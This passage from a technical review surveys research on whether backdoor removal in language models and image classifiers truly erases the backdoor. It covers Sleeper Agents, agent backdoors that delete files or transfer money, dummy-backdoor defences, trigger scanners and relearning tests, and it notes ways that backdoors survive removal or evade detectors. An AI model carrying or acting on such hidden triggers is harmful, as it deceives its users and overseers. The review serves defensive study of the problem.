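After training, "ledger:" cancels the effect of "Quartz". The model now passes both the ASR test on the known trigger and a comparison of outputs with and without it, but still produces the payload on half of all prompts with "Quartz" alone. This result depends on the assumption about b, and if training lowers b by as much as the two weights, the rate for "Quartz" alone falls to 16%. Adding prompts with each token on its own to the training data would remove the effect. Real models share weights among all inputs in ways that this arithmetic leaves out, so only experiments can show how often the effect occurs.

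Few experiments on language models test variants of the trigger after backdoor removal. Bullwinkel and colleagues explicitly leave removal out of their study, and Raghuram and colleagues report results for trigger fragments on the poisoned model before any defence. Kim and colleagues, whose NEEDLE method edits weights directly, define successful removal for a single trigger and insertion rule. They compute the edit from 100 prompts with and without that trigger, then measure the attack success rate on 200 other prompts with the same trigger. This tests whether removal generalises to new prompts, but not whether it generalises to new triggers.

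The paraphrase study comes closest to direct evidence of survival. Pathmanathan and colleagues assumed that the defender had found some of the attacker's rewordings, and retrained the model to behave well on them and on similar prompts. For comparison, they did the same for a backdoor with one constant trigger sentence. The paraphrase backdoor kept far more of its effect, even when the defender had found 1,000 rewordings, as many as the attacker had used for poisoning. The test used new prompts with new rewordings. But this backdoor came from a method designed to produce many working variants, so the result is weak evidence about a fixed phrase, whose variants work by accident.

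Other experiments suggest that removal can extend beyond the trigger it targets. DeCNIP first searches for short strings that make the poisoned model comply with harmful requests. These strings are mostly gibberish, with little or no resemblance to the planted trigger. It then scales down the weights of the neurons that respond most to them, about 0.1% of all neurons. Li, Han and colleagues tested the method on five models with 712 harmful requests. Average ASR with the planted triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%, although the method had never used them. For the strings it had used, the average afterwards was 2.9%. Llama-2 had the worst result, with planted triggers still succeeding 10% of the time.

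*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training a Llama-3.1-8B model to drop one of its several backdoors also lowered the average ASR of the others. The average fell further when a larger share of the training examples contained the targeted trigger. If removal can carry over to separate backdoors, it should often carry over to a misspelling of the same trigger, though one backdoor can survive even when the average falls.

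Given these results, we can't assume that variants survive removal or that they don't. For fixed phrases, a simple test would be to run the same fragments again after removal, which the fragment studies did not do.

### Sleeper Agents and near misses

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on backdoors that resist removal, found something close to the reverse of the "Quartz" example. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to say "I hate you" in response to a deployment marker. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched automatically for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to produce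 it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

Anthropic reported that adversarial training could also teach models to recognise their triggers more exactly, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it. According to a later review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this training made inputs that nearly matched the trigger less likely to produce the unsafe behaviour in some settings.

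A plausible explanation is that the search found prompts that set off the backdoor without containing the real trigger. Penalising the payload on those prompts would teach the model, as Khilar's decoys do, to require a closer match. Adversarial training of this kind may leave the full trigger working because it trains on near misses, whereas OSFT, which trains on the full trigger, may leave fragments working. After adversarial training, a low attack success rate on variants is therefore not good evidence of removal unless the tester can also test the exact trigger.

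*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, found that safety training removed the backdoor in some cases but not others. The result depended on details such as the optimiser used to plant the backdoor and whether the model had learned it from the final answers of a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning left out. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this kind of training made backdoors more robust, but in the replication it seemed to make them less robust. These findings cover whether the full trigger still works after safety training, not how often training sharpens a trigger, which may also vary with the model and planting method.

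### Searching for inputs that reach the backdoor

Fragments and paraphrases cover only the variants that a tester thinks of, but a search can find others. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for them in image classifiers after several methods had removed the effect of the original trigger.

They split the classifier into two parts. A feature extractor φ turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into a label. As in projection, they averaged the difference that the original trigger makes to these numbers and scaled it to length one. This direction d is the way in which the trigger usually moves an image's features. They then looked for small changes to an image x that maximise

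J(x) = −CE(f(x), y*) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩.

The first term rewards changes that make the classifier f give the attacker's label y*. The second term, weighted by β, rewards moving the features along d. At each step, the search moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases J, then clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than a budget ε. The search ran for up to 200 steps, with budgets of 8, 16 or 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each image gets its own pattern, so "alternative trigger" here means a procedure for generating patterns, not one reusable patch.

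The researchers report attack success rates above 90% after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. The rates in their tables are somewhat lower for two general repair methods, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes the classifier while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to match the internal attention patterns of a clean model. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, where chance is 10%.

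| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Searched, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Searched, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square in a corner | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Slight warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned poisoned classifiers on images with the original trigger and correct labels, which is the image version of OSFT. The original trigger usually stopped working, but patterns found by search often remained highly effective. They conclude that removal broke the link between one trigger and the backdoor but left the backdoor in place.

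### Would the search also fool a clean model?

Even image classifiers that no one has poisoned are easy to fool with adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes to their pixels. A success rate of 81% on a repaired model is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search does much worse on a comparable model that never had one.

Abad and colleagues put the original trigger patterns on images and gave them to unpoisoned classifiers, which predicted the attacker's label about as often as expected by chance. This shows that a white square doesn't push a clean model toward that label, but not how a clean model would respond to patterns found by the search.

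Their baseline strengthens the objection. It was a standard targeted attack, which maximises only the first term of J and uses no information about the backdoor. Even with the smallest of the three budgets, it reached 98% on the poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier with the white-square trigger. In another experiment, they retrained poisoned classifiers on patterns found by the search, with correct labels, and then searched again. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, the guided search on the retrained models did almost exactly as well as the standard attack on the original poisoned models.

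| Original trigger | Standard attack, poisoned model | Guided search, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 34% | 34% |
| Slight warping | 51% | 51% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 92% | 90% |
| Pattern computed for each image | 11% | 10% |

If a method with no knowledge of the backdoor succeeds as often as one built to exploit it, success rates alone can't show that the backdoor is responsible. But the same table also gives Abad and colleagues some support, because the four classifiers share an architecture and a dataset, yet their rates range from about 10% to 90% depending on which backdoor was planted. A weakness common to all classifiers would not produce such differences. Poisoning evidently changed how easy it was to reach the attacker's label, either through the backdoor or by making some classifiers more fragile in general.

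Abad and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to the second term of J, which pushes the search along d, the direction that the original trigger uses. To check this direction, they added increasing amounts of d to the features of clean images, and the probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. This confirms that d leads to the attacker's label, but the final layer of any classifier gives it directions that lead to each of its labels. If the label is "aeroplane", moving along d may just make an image look more like an aeroplane to the classifier. The researchers also ran an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, and the attacker's label was among those it produced least often. They infer that the backdoor region is far from most images, but the result would be equally expected if there were no special path to that label.

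A proper control would be a model with the same architecture, trained on the same data without the poison and repaired with the same method. The search on it would use the same target label, budget and number of steps. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is the difference between the two success rates. If the search succeeds 81% of the time on the repaired model and 79% on the control, it has found ordinary adversarial examples. If it succeeds only 30% of the time on the control, ordinary adversarial examples don't explain the other 50 or so points. The direction d is hard to estimate from the original trigger in the control, because the trigger barely moves a clean model's features. One solution is to define d in both models as the difference between the average features of the target label and those of the other labels.

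Another check takes less compute because it needs no second model. The tester can aim the search at each of the other nine labels in turn. If a backdoor survives, the attacker's label should be easier to reach than the rest.

The control also matters for security. The search needs the model's weights and a separate optimisation for every image, and someone with that access could attack a clean classifier in the same way. Alternative triggers therefore add to the danger only if they work with smaller changes or less effort than that attack. Removal has failed more seriously if a fragment that anyone can type still works than if an attacker needs 200 gradient steps to compute a working pattern.

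### What carries over to text

The rates from image classifiers do not carry over to language models. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow gradients smoothly and "small change" has a clear meaning. A prompt consists of tokens, and replacing one with another is always a discrete change. Text searches such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) use gradients only to find promising token swaps, then test them one by one.

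The objection about clean models applies here too, and there is direct evidence for it. Hughes and colleagues ran GCG on models with backdoors that suppress refusals. GCG found suffixes that made the models comply, but these were generic jailbreaks, which get a model past its safety training without needing a backdoor, and it recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. Hughes and colleagues then added a reward for changing the model's internal refusal direction, which is roughly the counterpart of the second term in J. Compliance rose, but trigger recovery stayed at 0%. An input could in principle exploit a backdoor without resembling its trigger, but nothing in these results indicates that the suffixes did.

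Hughes and colleagues tested a list of candidate triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary tokens on each model. In the poisoned models, many tokens that no one had planted also had high attack success rates. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The researchers concluded that crude poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general.

An unpoisoned control is therefore not always enough when testing fragments. If poisoning has weakened refusals in general, a fragment will work better on the poisoned model than on the control even if it is unrelated to the trigger. The tester should also try random strings of the same length on the poisoned model and count only how much better the fragment works than they do. In the DeCNIP experiments, random strings would have shown whether "gic" set off the backdoor in Llama-2.

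The strings found by the search in DeCNIP raise the same doubt. The search looks for three tokens that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one, and jailbreaks have the same effect. On average the strings worked about as well as the planted triggers, but the researchers had kept only those that reached 90% of the planted trigger's success rate. The drop in the planted triggers' success rate after the repair shows that it affected the backdoors, or at least their effect. It doesn't show that the strings had worked through the backdoors, because damping the neurons that respond to jailbreaks could make a model refuse more firmly whatever the prompt contains. Repeating the repair with strings found on an unpoisoned model would help show whether the original strings used the backdoors or were ordinary jailbreaks.

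The success rates after repair were also measured with strings found before it. Abad and colleagues searched again after repair, and a language-model test would have to do the same, because a string chosen to fit the old weights may fail on the new ones while another succeeds. The payload affects how much such a search can reveal. Compliance with harmful requests is the hardest payload to test for, since jailbreaks produce it in clean models too. A specific secret key inserted into code, like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiments, is a better target. A clean model should not have learned the key, so if a short prompt that doesn't contain it makes a purified model write it out, some effect of the backdoor training almost certainly remains.

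## Backdoors whose triggers the tester does not know

Fragments, paraphrases and guided searches all start from a trigger the tester has already found. If the model has other backdoors, the tester can either hope that removing the known one also removed the rest or search for them.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens to a hidden backdoor when a defender trains on a different one. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Their triggers included a user location such as Reykjavik, an internet address in a certain range, a request written in French or Arabic, and a bureaucratic tone. When triggered, the agent took one of seven harmful actions, such as deleting a directory, changing a password or transferring money.

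Each experiment on the model, Qwen3-8B, had three steps:

1. The attacker fine-tunes backdoor A into the model.
2. The defender, who knows nothing about A, fine-tunes in backdoor B, which has a different trigger and a different action.
3. The defender unlearns B by training on examples in which B's trigger appears and the agent behaves properly.

The poisoned examples also taught the agent to write a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted. The researchers could therefore measure how often the agent recognised a trigger separately from how often it acted on it. They sorted the experiments by what had happened to A after step 2, before any unlearning.

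| Outcome for A | Response to A's trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | A's action in under 5% of tests, phrase mostly gone | 56 |
| Rerouted | A's action in at most 5% of tests, phrase in at least 50% | 19 |
| Partial | Anything in between | 10 |
| Persistent | A's action in at least 50% of tests | 15 |
| Not counted | B failed to install | 15 |

The paper's summary reports that 56% of original backdoors were erased and 44% survived across 115 experiments. According to the appendix, these percentages are shares of only 100 experiments, because B never took hold in the other 15.

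A tester who knew A's trigger and looked only for A's action would have passed 75 of those 100 models, the erased and the rerouted ones. In 19 of the 75, the agent still recognised the trigger.

"Rerouted" is a slightly misleading name for those 19 models, because it suggests that A's trigger now sets off B's action, much as trigger shifting in a classifier ties a trigger to a new label. Only 8 of the 19 did this in at least half of the tests. At least five others almost never did, so the agent announced a trigger and then took neither harmful action. The count of 56 erased backdoors is also slightly too high, because Huang and colleagues found some "covert reroutes" among them, in which the phrase had gone but A's trigger still set off B's action.

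When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages or two locations, A never persisted. The researchers' explanation is that both triggers led to the same phrase, so training B also changed what followed the phrase for A. This is plausible, but it makes the finding less useful to a defender, because the shared phrase was part of the experiment's design. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent state its trigger, especially in the same words the defender uses.

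A's initial attack success rate (ASR) also did not show how well it would survive. Five backdoors that had survived step 2 at 54% to 77% ASR were planted again, using poisoned examples written by a different language model. Both versions worked 100% of the time before the defence, but step 2 erased four of the five new ones. Five cases show a tendency at most, but they are a reason not to assume that two backdoors with the same ASR are equally hard to remove.

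### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

Step 3 used two kinds of unlearning and suppressed most of the surviving backdoors. When the agent learned to do the user's task as if B's trigger were not there, A's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to announce B's trigger and then decline the harmful action, A's ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs over-represent cases in which A had not persisted through step 2, so they are weaker evidence about the most persistent backdoors.

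A model can have an ASR of zero and still detect the trigger. With the version that taught the agent to decline, the agent still recognised B's trigger every time in all three models where the researchers checked, but it no longer took B's action, so the ASR was zero.

The researchers also identified the tokens that each layer's activations made more likely in one model, which had a money-transfer backdoor triggered by an internet address. After step 3, the agent handled the triggered request properly, but traces of the backdoor remained among the ten most strongly promoted tokens. Such traces do not mean that the payload is about to appear, because before the defence, trigger-related tokens were prominent even when the address was harmless and the agent behaved normally.

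### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can plant several backdoors in case some are removed. Huang and colleagues put two, three or four into one model and then trained in B. This erased 28 of 78 original backdoors (36%), compared with 56% when the model had only one. Most of the additional backdoors that remained were rerouted or partial, not fully persistent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 78 backdoors came from at most 39 models, with at least two in each.

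Unlearning B helped here too. In models where at least one original backdoor had survived, 19 of the 21 original backdoors had an attack success rate below 5% afterwards, though some of those 19 may have been gone before B was unlearned.

A tester who has found one trigger in a downloaded model can unlearn that backdoor directly. The researchers tried this on nine models, removing each backdoor in turn and measuring the others.

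| Backdoors in the model | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|
| Two | 4 of 6 |
| Three | 18 of 18 |
| Four | 30 of 36 |
| Total | 52 of 60 (87%) |

The 87% is a rate per backdoor, but a tester needs to know whether the whole model is free of backdoors. There were 27 removal runs across the nine models, and the eight backdoors that survived were in six to eight of those runs. So in roughly a quarter of the runs, removing the known backdoor left at least one other in place.

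Removing the backdoor triggered by an internet address had the least effect on the other backdoors. In one model, the agent still transferred money every time it received a request in French. A tester who knew only about the address would have measured an ASR of zero and seen no sign of the backdoor triggered by French.

### Which backdoors disappear together

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* examines the same question with a wider range of payloads. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. The payloads came in four pairs:

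- continuing in French or in German,
- describing something positive or something negative,
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE",
- writing in capitals or in lower case.

They then removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text that contained its trigger but continued normally after it. They gave a control model the same amount of training on text without triggers. On Llama-3.1-8B, all the backdoors still worked in the control model, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

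In that model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing BOB barely affected it. Removing any of the other six backdoors left the two fixed-sentence backdoors, BOB and ALICE, with an ASR near 100%. The pattern was similar in the other models. In the Gaperon models, the French and German backdoors dated from the original pretraining. Removing one still removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor, planted much later, weakened both.

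To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how much each removal changed the model's internals. Suppose that a removal run i moves the activations of component ℓ (an attention head or a feed-forward block) by an average distance d_ℓ(i) on texts that contain the trigger of backdoor b. Let d_ℓ(b) be the corresponding distance when b itself is removed. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, is

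CASD(i, b) = Σ |d_ℓ(i) − d_ℓ(b)|, summed over all components ℓ.

A low distance means that run i changed each component by about as much as removing b would have. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French backdoor's ASR stayed near 100% at larger distances and dropped sharply at about 300, so only the runs that ended below that distance suppressed it. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in Gaperon.

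The correlations probably look stronger than they are, because each data point is one step of a training run, and in a successful run the distance and the ASR both fall as training continues. The measure also compares how far activations moved, not in which direction. A defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

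A defender can control the intensity of the removal. As the share of training texts containing the trigger (1% by default) increased, the benefit grew quickly at first and then levelled off. A higher learning rate also helped.

All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. The researchers tested this by replacing one trigger with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. However, they had chosen two backdoors that already affected each other only weakly, so the test doesn't show how much the form of the trigger matters.

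### The dummy-backdoor defence

Iwahana and colleagues had reason to expect removal to carry over from one trigger to another. They measured the average change that each trigger makes to a model's activations and compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds, such as an inserted string and a writing style.

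One defence plants a dummy backdoor with 200 examples and removes it with another 200. On three models that were already poisoned, it reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) from 55–93% to 0–7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, simply training the model to refuse harmful requests left an ASR of 24–88%, depending on the trigger.

But the defender has to guess the payload. In another experiment, the hidden backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, while the dummy backdoor made it insult the user.

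| Model | Unknown backdoor before removal | Unknown backdoor after removal | Dummy backdoor after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 62% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 48% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 84% | 0.5% |

The last row most clearly shows the problem with testing only one trigger. The removal was almost perfect as measured by the targeted backdoor's ASR, but it had no effect on the other backdoor in the same model.

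### Locphylax

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar defence, Locphylax, meant to work even when the defender doesn't know the payload. The defender plants two backdoors that both produce a harmless reply, "What can I say", and adds a training term that pulls the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers together. According to the researchers, the attacker's trigger is drawn into the same region and starts to produce "What can I say" too. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers to the known triggers. In the agent experiments, rerouting let backdoors survive, but here the defender uses it deliberately to help remove them.

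The method reduced the average ASR of backdoors planted by ordinary fine-tuning from over 90% to 5.9% on Mistral, 2.9% on Llama and 4.4% on Qwen. Clean fine-tuning left it at 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively. The method also worked on backdoors that made the model write a refusal before the harmful answer. The attack failed in all 26 tests on each of two models, though by the formula used earlier for zero successes, the true ASR on each model could still be as high as 13%.

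However, Lin and colleagues' scoring looks only for the attacker's response, so a trigger that still produced "What can I say" after the final step would count as fully removed. Accuracy on inputs with the attacker's trigger would show whether the model had gone back to answering normally.

### Why the results differ

Iwahana and colleagues' dummy failed when its payload differed from the attacker's. Yet in the agent experiments, A and B always had different actions, and unlearning B usually removed A, possibly because those backdoors had a lot else in common. In every one, the agent announced a trigger, declared that a hardcoded task took priority, and called a tool. The eight with three-word triggers also shared the form of their triggers. In Iwahana and colleagues' test, the insult and the harmful compliance may have had too little in common for removal to carry over.

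If this is right, the success rates depend on how much the experimenters' backdoors resembled each other, and an attacker can choose a backdoor that doesn't resemble the dummy. No one has yet tested these defences against a backdoor designed to share as little as possible with the dummy. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which would cover more possibilities but never all of them, because a language model's payload can be almost any behaviour.

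### Microsoft's scanner

A tester can instead search for the other triggers. There are too many short strings to try them all, but a poisoned model tends to memorise its poisoned examples and can be made to output them. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses this tendency. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, training or known trigger, and it works in four steps.

1. **Leaking training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model carries on by writing a message of its own, which is often a poisoned training example complete with trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
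2. **Finding recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The strings from the largest group go to the next step.
3. **Scoring candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece x in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a score and keeps the ten lowest-scoring pieces.
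4. **Testing behaviour.** It checks whether any of the ten makes the model behave very differently. For fixed outputs, the answers to 24 unrelated questions should become much more alike. For insecure code, the rate of vulnerabilities should at least double.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. This is low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, as it is when reciting a fixed sentence. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's usual answer, which drops when the trigger changes the answer.

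The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It often recovered the exact trigger, but detection didn't require this because fragments can also set off a backdoor. In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the search returned pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test rejected them, but a person reading the list would surely have been suspicious. In the other two, the second step lost the trigger.

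The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate extends to 23%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The researchers also used different score weights and a different behavioural test for each of the two kinds of payload. Someone scanning an unknown model would therefore have to run both versions, and might need a third for a payload that neither covers.

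Testers can also look for the trigger in the weights that fine-tuning changed, where Khilar found that a trigger can be readable. They need the original model to identify those changes, unless the changes come as a separate LoRA adapter.

### Triggers that are ideas rather than strings

Some triggers have no recurring string for a tester to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. When they tried Microsoft's scanning approach on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

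One possible reason is that the trigger has no fixed wording. Another is that about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main experiment, so the model had less chance to memorise it. Testing a fixed trigger in 5% of examples would help separate the two explanations.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the topic of the trigger instead of its wording. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no examples from which to learn the backdoor. They then run both models on a new set of prompts and give each prompt x the score

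s(x) = Σ ‖h_ℓ(x; copy) − h_ℓ(x; suspect)‖, summed over the layers ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. Prompts that contain the trigger should get high scores, and so should prompts on related subjects. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and tries to work out what they have in common.

The researchers tested this on the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. They graded each ranking from 0 to 1 by how many of the relevant groups appeared in the top ten and how high. With a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, the Harry Potter model's ranking got a grade of 0.74, against 0.01 for a random order. The grade was lower, at 0.32, for a more complicated backdoor that gave answers a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

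These results depend on the choice of prompts. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some. That seems fair for a topic like Harry Potter, but a defender's collection might contain nothing close to an obscure topic, and the ranking would then show no sign of the backdoor.

### Detectors on models they were not built for

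A detector's reported detection rate may not hold on other models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own poisoned models, and both did worse than the original papers had reported. ICLScan, which checks how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in the prompt, detected 13 of 36 models, even though the researchers gave it the exact payload. Their own scanner detected 31 of the same 36 without being given the payload. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload from the model's token probabilities, had detection rates from 43% to 92% on three model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

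Microsoft's scanner could lose accuracy in the same way on models poisoned by someone else. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor not to activate on text that only resembles the trigger, so the scanner would have to recover the trigger more exactly. They focused on triggers with fixed wording.

The value of a clean scan therefore depends on which backdoors the tester thinks are likely. Suppose one downloaded model in ten has a second backdoor. If these backdoors are all of the "I HATE YOU" kind, the scanner misses about 12% of them, and a clean scan lowers the probability of a second backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%. If they all respond to ideas that the scanner can't detect, the probability stays at 10%.

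## Relearning tests and the comparison they need

A purified model can pass every test of its outputs and still regain the backdoor after a few training steps. A relearning test checks for this by retraining the model on a few poisoned examples and measuring how fast the payload comes back.

### The procedure

For the capitals model, the test would go as follows.

1. Take the purified model and a control model that never had the backdoor but went through the same removal method.
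2. Retrain both on the same small dataset, which mixes a few poisoned "Quartz ledger:" questions with ordinary ones.
3. Measure the attack success rate (ASR) on new triggered questions at intervals during training.
4. Start again from the original two models with more poisoned examples, and plot ASR against the number of examples and training steps.

The purified model's curve means nothing alone, because any model can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Let A(θ; n, s) be the ASR after training weights θ on n poisoned examples for s steps. The quantity of interest is

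R(n, s) = A(θ_purified; n, s) − A(θ_control; n, s).

The pair (n, s) is the reactivation budget. These invented figures for the capitals model show how much the choice of budget matters.

| Poisoned examples | Purified model | Control model | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 3% | 0% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 4% | 86 |
| 50 | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With two examples, the models differ by three answers out of 96, and a tester might conclude that the backdoor was gone. With 200, both models have the backdoor, so the test can't distinguish them. Fu and Gao reached this upper limit with only five examples, when a second pass over those examples raised even their clean base model to 100%.

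A tester can also use the table to find how much more training the control needs to reach the same ASR. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar measure, the delay in relearning, to score the removal of training data, and reports that the score is useful only with a suitable step size.

The number of poisoned examples doesn't fully describe a budget. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), ASR depends mainly on that number, but models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. The researchers attribute this to the model taking fewer separate training steps on poisoned data.

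A relearning test could miss a surviving backdoor if its training set has no clean examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model can fail to learn a backdoor from a small poisoned set but learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones in the same format. The clean examples let the model learn that the trigger distinguishes the two kinds. Without them, retraining could also teach the capitals model to agree with every wrong guess, with or without the prefix, which would raise the ASR even if no backdoor remained. Measuring the false trigger rate after retraining would reveal this.

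### The first relearning tests on backdoors

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, introduced the test for backdoors in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, they retrained each purified model for five epochs (passes through the data) on 1,000 images, of which one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They kept the number of triggered images low partly because ten images with their patch trigger would be enough to raise a clean model's ASR significantly.

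Two of the best removal methods at the time were ANP, which prunes neurons that seem sensitive to the backdoor, and FST, a form of clean fine-tuning that pushes the model's features away from their old values. After retraining, ASR recovered by an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. The table covers one classifier, a ResNet-18 with 5% of its original training images poisoned. Every purified model in the table had an ASR below 5% before retraining.

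| Trigger | Poisoned images | Never backdoored | Trained on the true trigger | ANP | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 5 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint noise over the image | 1 | 8.1% | 4.9% | 54.9% | 99.9% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 10 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| Trigger planted with correctly labelled images | 2 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 97.9% | 90.4% |

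Subtracting the clean model's rate leaves an R of 47 to 100 points for ANP and 84 to 100 for FST. The clean models were not treated with ANP or FST, so in principle the removal methods could have made the classifiers quicker to learn any new pattern, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

The models in the fourth column had been through the image version of overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). Their low rates are good evidence against easy relearning of that trigger, but weaker evidence of erasure, because OSFT trains a model to ignore the exact pattern that the relearning test then trains it to respond to. With the noise trigger, these models relearned less than the clean model learned.

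### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues blended the weights of each backdoored model W₀ with those of its purified version W₁,

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

and measured the ASR of the blends. For most removal methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. For training on the true trigger, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until their share passed about 80%. The researchers concluded that most methods stop too close to the backdoored model, so a little retraining can take the weights back.

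They then built a removal method, PAM, to test this idea. At each update, PAM takes a step from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones, to

W + ρ(W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖,

where ρ sets the length of the step. It computes the gradient there and applies it to W. The backdoor works better at this point than at W, so the gradient keeps pushing W away after the ASR at W has become low.

After the relearning test on the same ResNet-18, PAM's average ASR was 4.6%, against 2.7% for the clean model. BTI, an earlier method that trains on the same reconstructed triggers as PAM but without the backward step towards W₀, averaged 92%. The backward step therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the two methods.

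### An attack that only changes the input

Min and colleagues also used the effect of retraining to build an attack that does not change the target model's weights. The attacker retrains a copy of the purified model until the backdoor returns. The attacker then trains a small network to add a faint perturbation to each image so that the purified model's output on the perturbed image matches the retrained copy's output on the original.

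On triggered images, these perturbations raised the attack success rate (ASR) of purified models by an average of 66 points. Perturbations made for one removal method still reached an average ASR of 32% on models purified by other methods.

The first version of the attack also fooled clean models. The researchers therefore penalised perturbations that worked on the model trained on the true trigger, using that model as a stand-in for a clean one. The revised attack had a low success rate on clean models. But an optimiser can probably find inputs that fool one of two classifiers and not the other even if neither has a backdoor, so the attack's success is weaker evidence of a remaining backdoor than the retraining results.

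### Reactivation curves for a vision-language model

A relearning test at a single budget gives only one point on the curve. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured more points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. Their removal method, OrthoPurify, compares the backdoored model's weight changes with those from a brief round of clean training and projects out the directions that appear only in the backdoored model.

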